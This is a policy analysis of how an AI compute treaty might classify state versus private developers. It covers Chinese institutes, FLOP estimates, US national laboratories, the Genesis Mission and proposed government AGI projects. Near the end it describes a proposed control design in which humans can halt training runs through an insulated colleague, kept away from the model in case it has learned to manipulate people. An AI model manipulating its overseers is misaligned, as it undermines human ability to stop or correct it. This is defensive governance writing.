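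Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what the Chinese state could compel with what it does in an ordinary year. The contract data show thousands of organisations competing for fairly small sums, which suggests that the PLA can't ordinarily just take what it needs. But the data can't show what would happen if the PLA badly wanted one company's best model. That case matters more for a treaty, because a government would be most tempted to use its power over a company when the company's model was exceptionally capable.

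The Chinese government presents military-civil fusion as a normal way to develop the economy and national defence together, and says other countries, including the United States, do the same. This claim has some basis, because Chinese policymakers studied American practice when they designed the policy under Hu. The foreign ministry called the 2026 list another case of Washington "overstretching the concept of national security". On 22 June two Chinese ministries imposed restrictions on a total of 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) calls these restrictions a likely response to the list.

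Beijing can cite American defence contracting to support its argument. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Asia Times reports that American forces later used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. If China listed American military companies using criteria as broad as those of Section 1260H, the list would probably include all four developers.

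The comparison has limits, though. Anthropic publicly refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In response, the US government declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and banned federal agencies from using Claude, although the armed forces reportedly kept using it in Iran. Alibaba or Baidu probably could not defy the PLA as openly, and outsiders might never learn of a private refusal.

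### The effect on an owner-based exemption

Military-civil fusion encourages organisations to divide the six roles between them, which makes it harder to decide whether an exemption covers a particular training run. Suppose the company in the running example were Chinese, with no state shareholders, a few PLA contracts and a subsidy from MIIT. It would be a nontraditional vendor under CSET's method but could be a military company under the American criteria. The problem would be manageable if the treaty specified which role counted, since a contract for translation software does not make a company's other training runs military.

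Military-civil fusion causes more trouble for verification. The PLA publishes some contracts, but a company's absence from them would not prove that it does no military work. The 1260H cases show how badly a foreign government can judge military ties from outside, even with an intelligence service and years to prepare. US officials misread a fund report in one case and relied on evidence they would not publish in another. Kot's account of export controls suggests that China's rivals would have reason to assume the worst under a treaty. They might then treat every large Chinese developer as part of the state, regardless of the exemption's wording.

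The policy also makes a developer's status easier to change. A company seeking an exemption for state programmes could apply for a research contract, join a laboratory with a defence university or seek one of the state's many industrial titles. None of this would look suspicious, because the government has encouraged such steps for years. If the treaty instead exempted private firms, a state-owned group could move its AI team into a new company and sell the shares to the managers, while the army kept buying the results. Drafters could make both moves harder by looking at who directed the training run and who kept the weights, but China's public contract notices contain the least information about those two roles.

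## State-funded research institutes that train large models

A publicly funded institute that belongs to no ministry is hard to classify as either a state or a private developer. It has no shareholders, so the ownership thresholds in the trade agreements don't apply to it. It rarely aims to make a profit, so it usually falls outside their definition of a state-owned enterprise. Training a model is hardly an exercise of governmental authority, which the WTO's test and Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility require. But the institute isn't a private company either, because a government may have founded it, pay most of its bills and choose its director.

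A state-funded research institute that trains large models could fall outside both an exemption for state programmes and an exemption for private companies. If the drafters defined state programmes by their funding, the first exemption would also cover many university laboratories.

### Three institutes in China

The Chinese government calls such bodies "new-type research and development institutions". National guidelines from 2019 allow them to register as public institutions, companies or private non-enterprise units (roughly, private non-profits). Two institutes with the same funder and kind of work can therefore differ in legal form.

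The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. Its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. In 2021 it presented WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led that project, had already co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot AI. A photograph in The Wire China (2025) shows BAAI's director on stage with the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest at the academy's 2024 conference. Much of the knowledge behind China's private developers passed through a publicly backed project, though this does not prove that the academy influences what those companies train.

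In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Exporters now need a licence to send it anything that US export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default.

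The academy replied that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. American officials named no model, chip or military customer in their notice, so outsiders can't judge the accusation. It could be true even if the academy is a private non-profit, since such an institution can build models for an army. Being private also hadn't protected Zhipu, a company that officials listed in January 2025 (Federal Register (2025)).

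Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 as what China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* calls a "national-level new-type research institute". An unsigned directory, LabIndex's *PJLab*, names the Shanghai city government as its founder and Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company SenseTime as partners. Other evidence supports the link with SenseTime. Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the company, also led the laboratory and spoke for it when it began a partnership with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). Lin Dahua, who works on large models at SenseTime, has also been a leading scientist at the laboratory since November 2021.

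A treaty rule based on who employs the engineers would give two results for Lin. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also came from industry and had worked at IBM and the retailer JD.com, according to the *Profile* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes the laboratory's newest large model, a 397-billion-parameter system for scientific work.

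Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has the closest ties to government of the three. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set it up in 2018, according to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, and IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range* reports that they also paid for it. Some of its work has clear military uses, and analysts believe the PLA uses its cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. The laboratory is also on the US Entity List.

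Huawei and Baidu have used Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain computers to help train language models. Huawei developed Cloud Brain II with the laboratory and supplied the processors (Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020)). In 2022, the two formed a joint research team (MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022)). When a company trains a model on such a machine, the public owns the chips, but the company may fill every other role in the training. The laboratory also trains its own model, PengCheng Mind, on Chinese hardware and software.

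### Switzerland, Abu Dhabi and the United States

The Swiss model Apertus has a much clearer legal position. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the decision to the launch of Alps and to a wish for national control over AI. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of chip time, and the universities' governing board gave money. Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, describes itself as the most notable outside contributor.

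*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the university scientists and the centre's engineers divided the work. The scientists chose the model's design, curated the data and wrote the scripts that ran the training. The engineers kept the machine stable, moved the data to faster storage and rewrote one part of the code so that it would run at scale. Employees of Nvidia and the computer maker HPE co-wrote the paper. The developers publish the weights under an open licence, so anyone can keep a copy.

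On this evidence, almost any test based on the six roles would class Apertus as a state model. An exemption for state programmes would cover it with little dispute, even though the canton of Ticino uses it to translate documents. The same exemption might not cover the Beijing academy, which the United States accuses of building models for defence.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is also clearly public, as it is part of a government research council. In 2023 it trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, so an Emirati state project used chips owned by an American company. The council later set up a company, AI71, to sell products that use Falcon. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a publicly funded university in the same city, shares more of the work with companies. It developed the Arabic model Jais in 2023 with the American chipmaker Cerebras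 and a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42, and all three organisations are listed on the paper. In late 2025 the university released a larger model, K2-V2.

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is a private non-profit that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up in 2014. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, committed $75 million to its open models and Nvidia committed $77 million. If only those two sums counted, a majority-payer rule would class the project as private, but another $3 million from the federal government would make it a state programme. The institute differs in this respect from the Department of Energy's laboratories, which the government owns.

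### Which institutes a training limit would reach

Most developers don't publish the FLOP of their training runs, but outsiders can estimate it. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or images that the model learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), for example, describes a Shanghai model with a trillion parameters that uses 22 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on a further 6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 22 billion × 6 trillion, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate excludes the later reinforcement learning.

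The table compares one large training run from each institute with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, regards as the largest known training run. Peng Cheng Laboratory reports 200 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens for PengCheng Mind, with training still under way. *Apertus* (2025) gives its own figure.

| Developer | Model | Estimated FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
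| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Emu3.5 (2025) | 2 × 10^24 | 250 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1-Pro (2026), further training only | 8 × 10^23 | 630 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | PengCheng Mind 200B | At least 1.2 × 10^24 | Up to 420 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 130 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | K2-V2 (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 100 |
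| ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 74 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 450 |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | – |

The gap with the best commercial models of 2026 is wider still. Their developers don't publish the figures, but Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest runs would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, some 370 times the Apertus figure. MERICS's description of laboratories like Shanghai's as frontrunners in advanced AI development may be fair for research on safety or scientific models, but not for the size of their training runs.

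Whether the institutes need an exemption depends on where negotiators set the ceiling. At 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the running example, none of them would come near it. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027, so the ceiling would restrict almost only companies. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which every run in the table except the Shanghai one would exceed. The Shanghai run would probably exceed their limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

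Even routine updates could exceed that second limit. The July 2026 release of Apertus added support for images and audio to the existing model, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 1.5 million chip-hours of further training for the larger version. The original run took a little over 6 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at the same rate in both runs, the update used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, seventeen times the limit.

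The institutes' figures are low partly by choice. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS (2026) that the project is not about competing with companies' frontier models. The institutes' machines could do more. At the rate of the original Apertus run, all 10,752 of the main chips in Alps would need almost a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and other scientists could not use them during that time. Peng Cheng Laboratory announced a larger computer in 2023, with a planned speed of up to 16,000 petaflops, or 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second (Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023)). If built to that plan and run at 30 per cent of full speed, it would take about eight months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. An exemption for public institutes that seems harmless now could cover a frontier-sized run within a few years, especially if a government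 gave one institute a whole national machine.

### Whose model is Intern-S1-Pro?

*Intern-S1-Pro* lists a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory as its only author. The team made the Intern-S1-Pro model by enlarging an earlier one. *Intern-S1* (2025) explains that the earlier model's language component was Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had trained and released for anyone to use. The laboratory added its own component for reading images and trained the combination on another 5 trillion tokens.

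The formula gives a rough estimate of each organisation's contribution. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token. *ÜberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for smaller Qwen3 models, and if the large model had the same number, Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. The laboratory used about 8.4 × 10^23 on Intern-S1 and 7.9 × 10^23 on Intern-S1-Pro. Alibaba therefore did roughly three-quarters of the computation behind Intern-S1-Pro.

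| Role | Alibaba's stage | The laboratory's two stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | Alibaba | The laboratory, with public support |
| Owning the chips | Presumably Alibaba | Not public |
| Employing the engineers | Alibaba | The laboratory |
| Supplying the data | Alibaba | The laboratory, with some image captions from a model that it adapted from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
| Directing the run | Alibaba | The laboratory |
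| Keeping the weights | Anyone | Anyone |

Developers usually name a model after whoever trained it last. Intern-S1-Pro belongs to a state-backed institute under that convention, but a rule based on who did most of the computation would assign it to a private company. The institute has continued to build on company models, and the 35-billion-parameter version of its next model started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*). It could do this without Alibaba's agreement or knowledge.

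A treaty could avoid the dispute by treating whoever carried out each training run as that run's developer, regardless of the finished model's name. Alibaba would be responsible for the first run and the laboratory for the next two. The parties would then need a separate rule on adding up the FLOP across runs, because the three runs total about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP but two of them are each below 10^24.

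Separating the stages doesn't help when an institute and a company carry out the same training run. In 2021, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory jointly released a 260-billion-parameter model called PCL-Baidu Wenxin. Baidu's researchers also published it as ERNIE 3.0 Titan, after the company's own series of models. An inspector who saw only the second name would have taken the model for a Baidu product rather than a joint project.

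## US national laboratories and frontier AI companies

The US government owns most of its largest research laboratories but pays companies, universities and non-profit organisations to run them, an arrangement that long predates language models. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and much of its physics research, has 17 national laboratories, and several frontier developers now work with them. Most of this work uses or tests models that a company has already trained. One project, announced in July 2026, is meant to train a new model on the laboratories' own material, and the developer of that model is much harder to classify as public or private.

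### How contractors run government laboratories

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a contractor supplies the staff and manages daily operations. The United States adopted this arrangement widely during the Second World War, when it needed far more munitions than its own arsenals could make. Contractors now run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The department itself runs only the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

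The laboratory's scientists and director work for the contractor. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress, that many federal limits on pay and hiring therefore don't apply, which helps the laboratories recruit. Some contractors are partly public. UT-Battelle, the non-profit company that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has two equal members: Battelle, a private research institute, and the University of Tennessee, a public university.

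The government sets the laboratories' missions and budgets, and the contractors manage the research. Criteria that officials set in 1967 require a centre of this type to work under federal direction, get at least 70 per cent of its money from the government and use mostly federally owned or funded facilities. Current rules also require it to act with objectivity and independence. In return, it may see sensitive government data that an ordinary contractor would not.

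The balance of authority between officials and contractors can change without a change of ownership. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered the department to let less senior managers approve construction and equipment projects costing up to $300 million. The department's science office has since passed that authority to laboratory directors for 20 projects at nine laboratories. GAO warned that this could reduce federal oversight, which it had already criticised for more than 30 years. If a treaty's rules depended on who directed a training run, a similar order could move decisions about the run from an official to a contractor's employee.

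Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and non-profit contractors can usually keep the patents on what their staff invent, with exceptions for weapons work, while the government receives a free licence. When a large company runs the laboratory, the Department of Energy owns the inventions unless it waives its rights. These rules don't fit AI models well, because a file of weights is not a patentable invention. The contract's terms on data and software would matter more, and they usually give the government broad rights over data produced with its money.

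### What each kind of agreement transfers

An AI company can work with a laboratory under several kinds of agreement, and press releases tend to call all of them partnerships.

| Agreement | What the government side gives | What the company gives | Who usually keeps the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorandum of understanding | Information and a willingness to negotiate | The same | There are no results to divide yet |
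| Cooperative research and development agreement | Staff, equipment, facilities or data, but no money | Money, staff, equipment or models | Each side keeps its own inventions, and the company can license the laboratory's |
| Work paid for by an outside party | The laboratory's staff and machines | The full cost | Often the company |
| Procurement contract | Money | A product or service | The company keeps its product, and the government gets what it bought |

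These differences would matter under a treaty rule based on who paid for a training run. The law forbids the laboratory to pay the company under a cooperative agreement, so the laboratory contributes things like staff time and computing. If it lent the company a supercomputer for a month, it could value the loan at the cost of the electricity or at the price of renting similar chips, and that choice could decide which side had paid the majority of the cost. The ministry in the running example could not make its 40 per cent payment under such an agreement and would need a procurement contract or a grant.

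A company could pay a laboratory to train a model on government chips with the laboratory's engineers, and then take the weights. Gallo notes that a laboratory may not use its privileged access to information or equipment to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. This rule does not bind the laboratory's parent organisation. For example, a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, so a treaty that gave the subsidiary state status would need to specify whether the rest of Honeywell had it too.

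### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI, on 24 November 2025. His executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it with the Manhattan Project. The order instructs the energy secretary to build a shared computing platform and use federal data to train "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to particular fields. The secretary must also draw up standard agreements for sharing models with outside partners and decide who will own the resulting inventions. The law firm Carlton Fields, in its commentary *Launching the Genesis Mission*, expects that companies will have to negotiate those points in detail.

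LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, points out that an executive order cannot provide money or new legal powers. The department announced $320 million for the mission in December 2025. That is less than the chips alone would cost in the running example, and the department has many projects to pay for. It has turned to partners for some of its new supercomputers, working with AMD on Lux and with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and Solstice (Department of Energy (2026)). According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, Trump also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission, but the House signalled it would leave the money out.

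On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as chipmakers and cloud companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) gives the full list. Some of the 24 already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed interest. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* describes one start-up, Radical AI, that had no active project with the department but had negotiated the wording of its memorandum to suit its work.

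OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements, which would define any specific project. A foreign inspector who found OpenAI's name among the 24 would therefore learn almost nothing about who pays for its training runs or directs them.

Such lists also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Energy Department then began reviewing its contracts with Anthropic, a spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor. An undated list of partners on the department's website names OpenAI, Google and xAI but not Anthropic. It also omits Reflection AI, a start-up that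 signed a memorandum in May 2026, so a company's absence from the list doesn't prove that the department has dropped it.

The mission has still grown quickly. Its first-year portfolio reached 297 projects in October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Most public information about the frontier developers' role in the mission concerns finished models.

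### Using and testing finished models

OpenAI has installed its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia can use them. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal.

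Running OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, requires a copy of their weights, so a government site now holds weights that a private company trained. A treaty that defined the developer as whoever holds the weights would make Los Alamos a developer of OpenAI's models, although it had no part in training them. Drafters who wanted to use that definition would have to distinguish permission to run a model from the right to copy or change it.

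When Trump issued his order, Anthropic's Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people (Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026)). Anthropic had also announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission that could affect work at all 17 laboratories. EnergyNow (2025) reported that the company would provide a dedicated team of engineers to build AI agents, connections to the laboratories' tools and data, and "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular tasks. The engineers would be doing government work, but none of these products requires changing Claude's weights. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a similar access programme for all 17 laboratories, beginning with AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans.

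Testing a model for dangerous knowledge requires closer cooperation, because only people with security clearances can judge whether some answers about nuclear weapons are accurate. Anthropic and the NNSA began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a separate system that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology, which Anthropic said was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos to test whether scientists can safely use its models in biology laboratories.

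Test results can influence later training. OpenAI took part in an event at nine laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for future systems. If a company retrains its model because NNSA experts found a dangerous answer, the government has influenced the new training run. But under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a finding that a model is unsafe is not an instruction to train another one. The case would be different if officials specified the change and could stop the company from continuing without it.

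### Training on the laboratories' material

A laboratory could count as a developer only if it takes part in training the model. The Genesis Mission has planned for this from the beginning. Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission* (2026), a slide deck from May, describes the shared platform's "intelligence layer," which will learn from the national laboratories' datasets.

That month Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models that anyone can download, seemed likely to provide it. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), the company would supply models that the Energy Department could customise with its own data, and would use the department's computers as the models were deployed in research projects. The company promised a platform "purpose-built for scientific discovery", according to Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*, but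 the agreement was again a memorandum of understanding.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) named the American start-up Arcee AI alone as its partner for Genesis-Science-1, the Genesis Mission's first open-weight science model. A marketing blog post, Enterprise DNA's *DOE's Genesis Mission formalizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI*, claimed that Reflection, another American start-up, was building the model with Arcee, but the department's announcement does not support this. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in October, and Forlini (2026) presents it as the company's own in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

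Reflection's agreement could still lead to a joint model. If engineers from both sides trained Beam further on a laboratory's data, Reflection and the laboratory would have to agree on who was in charge of that training run.

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters for long scientific tasks, such as repairing old code or restarting a failed simulation. Arcee secured the computing power and is training the model. Department of Energy scientists help choose the problems, provide data and practice tasks, and judge whether the finished model's work is sound. Arcee promised to release the weights before the end of 2026, but had apparently not done so by early December.

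The Department of Energy's Argonne laboratory hosts a website where universities, companies and other organisations can offer scientific text, code and worked examples for AI training. The department controls the selection, with advice from academic, laboratory and industry partners (Department of Energy, 2026). Contributors keep ownership of their material and set conditions for its use. The first batch for the early stages of training was due on 28 August and the first for later adjustment on 14 September, with new application deadlines expected every three months.

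| Role | Who holds it for Genesis-Science-1 | Which way it points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | Arcee secured the computing, but the source of the money is unclear | Open |
| Owning the chips | Unclear; both partners have invited others to provide more capacity | Open |
| Employing the engineers | Arcee, with help from laboratory staff who work for contractors | Mostly private |
| Supplying the data | The laboratories, Arcee and outside contributors | Mixed |
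| Directing the run | Arcee leads development, while the department selects contributions | Mostly private |
| Keeping the weights | Anyone, after release | Both |

Arcee is also building Genesis-Science-1 on the next generation of its own Trinity models. As with Intern-S1-Pro, a company's training run may therefore account for much of the computation, with the public contribution coming mostly in the later stages. Material that arrived early enough could also have been used in the first stage, but only the training records would show whether it was.

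The project is probably large enough for its status to matter under a low ceiling. If the model used 22 billion parameters for each token, like the Shanghai laboratory's trillion-parameter model, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter and token counts are guesses, but the result is above the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose and far below the 10^26 limit in the running example.

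### Attribution and public-body status

The Energy Department is an organ of the state, so its choice of data for Genesis-Science-1 is state conduct. The laboratory scientists work for contractors, but their contribution would probably also count as state conduct, because they are carrying out a programme the department set up. Neither fact establishes who trained the model. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company leads model development. Under the effective control test, the training run would be private unless the department could order Arcee to start, change or stop it.

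The case is closer under the looser test of overall control. The department helps plan the project and will judge the results, which is more than an ordinary customer does. A court would also look for money or equipment from the state, and there is no clear public evidence of either. If Arcee finished the training on one of the department's supercomputers, a lawyer who favoured that test could reasonably attribute the training run to the state.

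Officials have already described the model as partly theirs. A headline on the Argonne website calls it the Department of Energy's "First Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research", and Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, says in the department's *About Genesis-Science-1* that the model is "trained on the real work of the national laboratories". These statements fall short of the clear adoption that Article 11 requires, but a government that wanted an exemption for state programmes could easily make a stronger one.

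Under the WTO's public-body test, one project with the department would not make Arcee a public body, because it sells models to businesses and has no obvious governmental authority. The case for calling a contractor that runs Los Alamos a public body is much stronger. It does the government's work year after year, in government buildings and mostly with government money, and that work includes designing nuclear weapons. Those who argue that it is not a public body could point to its freedom to hire and to the rule that it must act independently, much as India's defenders pointed to NMDC's freedom in commercial matters.

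If Los Alamos staff trained the same model on Venado, most lawyers would probably call it a state model, even though no federal employee had written any of the code. With Arcee in charge, they would more likely call it private. Changing the classification would require a different division of work and a different agreement, but the data, purpose and finished weights could stay the same.

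## Government-led AGI projects run by contractors

Genesis-Science-1 is a small joint project by frontier standards. Several American writers expect or recommend a much larger one, in which the government would take charge of training the country's most capable model. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Most of the proposals leave the engineering to private companies, so it is unclear whether the project would count as the government's under an owner-based exemption.

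### The proposals from 2024 to 2026

The best-known forecast is from June 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of AI companies, cloud companies and the government, rather than the army employing the researchers. He defines superintelligence as AI systems "much smarter than humans" and treats AGI as the stage just before it.

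Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 there had been no merger and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, though the forecast still has time to come true. In September 2026, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

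The first proposal in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, approved the report unanimously. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts, as the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had.

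In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on more than 100 interviews about how to secure such a project. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. They don't choose between nationalising the companies, hiring them and only offering them incentives. But they suggest that the Department of Energy should supervise, because most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day.

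Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the government has already taken direct control and asks how to make the result less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A more recent essay, the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, proposes an industry-led consortium and defines AGI as requiring only human-level performance across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. Because these definitions differ so much, a treaty clause that exempted "the national AGI project" would leave unclear when the project had reached its goal and the exemption should end.

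### Who would fill each role

The proposals leave many details open, so the table gives the likeliest arrangement for each of the four main designs.

| Role | Full nationalisation | Consortium under government direction | One prime contractor | Private companies under state security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | State | Investors and state | State | Companies |
| Owning the chips | State | Mostly the member companies | State or contractor | Companies |
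| Employing the engineers | State | Companies | Contractor | Companies, with state vetting |
| Supplying the data | State, from the former companies | Companies and agencies | Both | Companies |
| Directing the run | State | A joint board or a government director | State sets the goals; contractor manages | Companies |
| Keeping the weights | State | Depends on the charter | State, perhaps with a copy for the contractor | Companies, at guarded sites |
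| Whose run under effective control | State's | State's only if officials can order or stop it | State's only if officials direct the run itself | Private |

Full nationalisation has supporters outside the national-security world. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies for next to nothing. A nationalised project would be easy to classify as a government project because the state would fill every role.

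A consortium is the hardest to classify, and its source of funding would be a particularly bad criterion. Harris and Harris expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and concluded that the government could hardly pay for the whole project. They suggested that private investors fund capabilities work in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. If projects were classified by who paid most of the bill, this one would probably count as private, even if a cabinet department supervised it and intelligence officers worked inside it.

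Sematech was a consortium of American chipmakers founded in the 1980s. Its member companies set the research agenda, but the government contributed slightly more money, about $870 million to the companies' $863 million over the partnership's life, according to the Hamiltonian Journal. A rule based on who paid the majority would therefore have made Sematech a state body. The journal proposes a consortium with the same structure, including matched funding and a private majority on the board. It would arrange electricity, computing and shared research but could not develop its own AGI products, so the companies would presumably still train the frontier models themselves.

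Heavy state security changes how a company looks much more than who directs its training runs. Situational Awareness describes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and less freedom for researchers to leave. The company's chief scientist could still be choosing the model's size under these conditions, though an inspector who saw soldiers at the gate might reasonably assume that the state was in charge.

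### A design with a board that approves training

The design by Hastings-Woodhouse is the most detailed about who may start and stop a training run. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject any large model trained at a new level of computation. Before such a run, the technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk was acceptable), and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The staff would need further approval after the first long computation, before using the model inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it more access to data or systems.

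Anyone on the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order an immediate stop, which would go through the same colleague because the data centre would have no outside connection. Contractors would work inside the project and have the same right as government employees to report dangers and formally dissent.

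The project's leadership would make a training run attributable to the state under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, because the design assumes that the government controls development directly and can order a run as well as forbid one. The board alone would not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licences don't turn private power stations into government ones. If companies kept control of development and only the board remained, the same safety rules would apply to private training.

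A separate team, probably at a national laboratory such as Sandia, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. It would work outside the secret core of the project so that it could cooperate with foreign researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse includes this team so that the government can stop racing and negotiate if it finds it cannot build AGI safely. An exemption for state projects would weaken that plan, because the team's methods would be used to check everyone's training except the government's.

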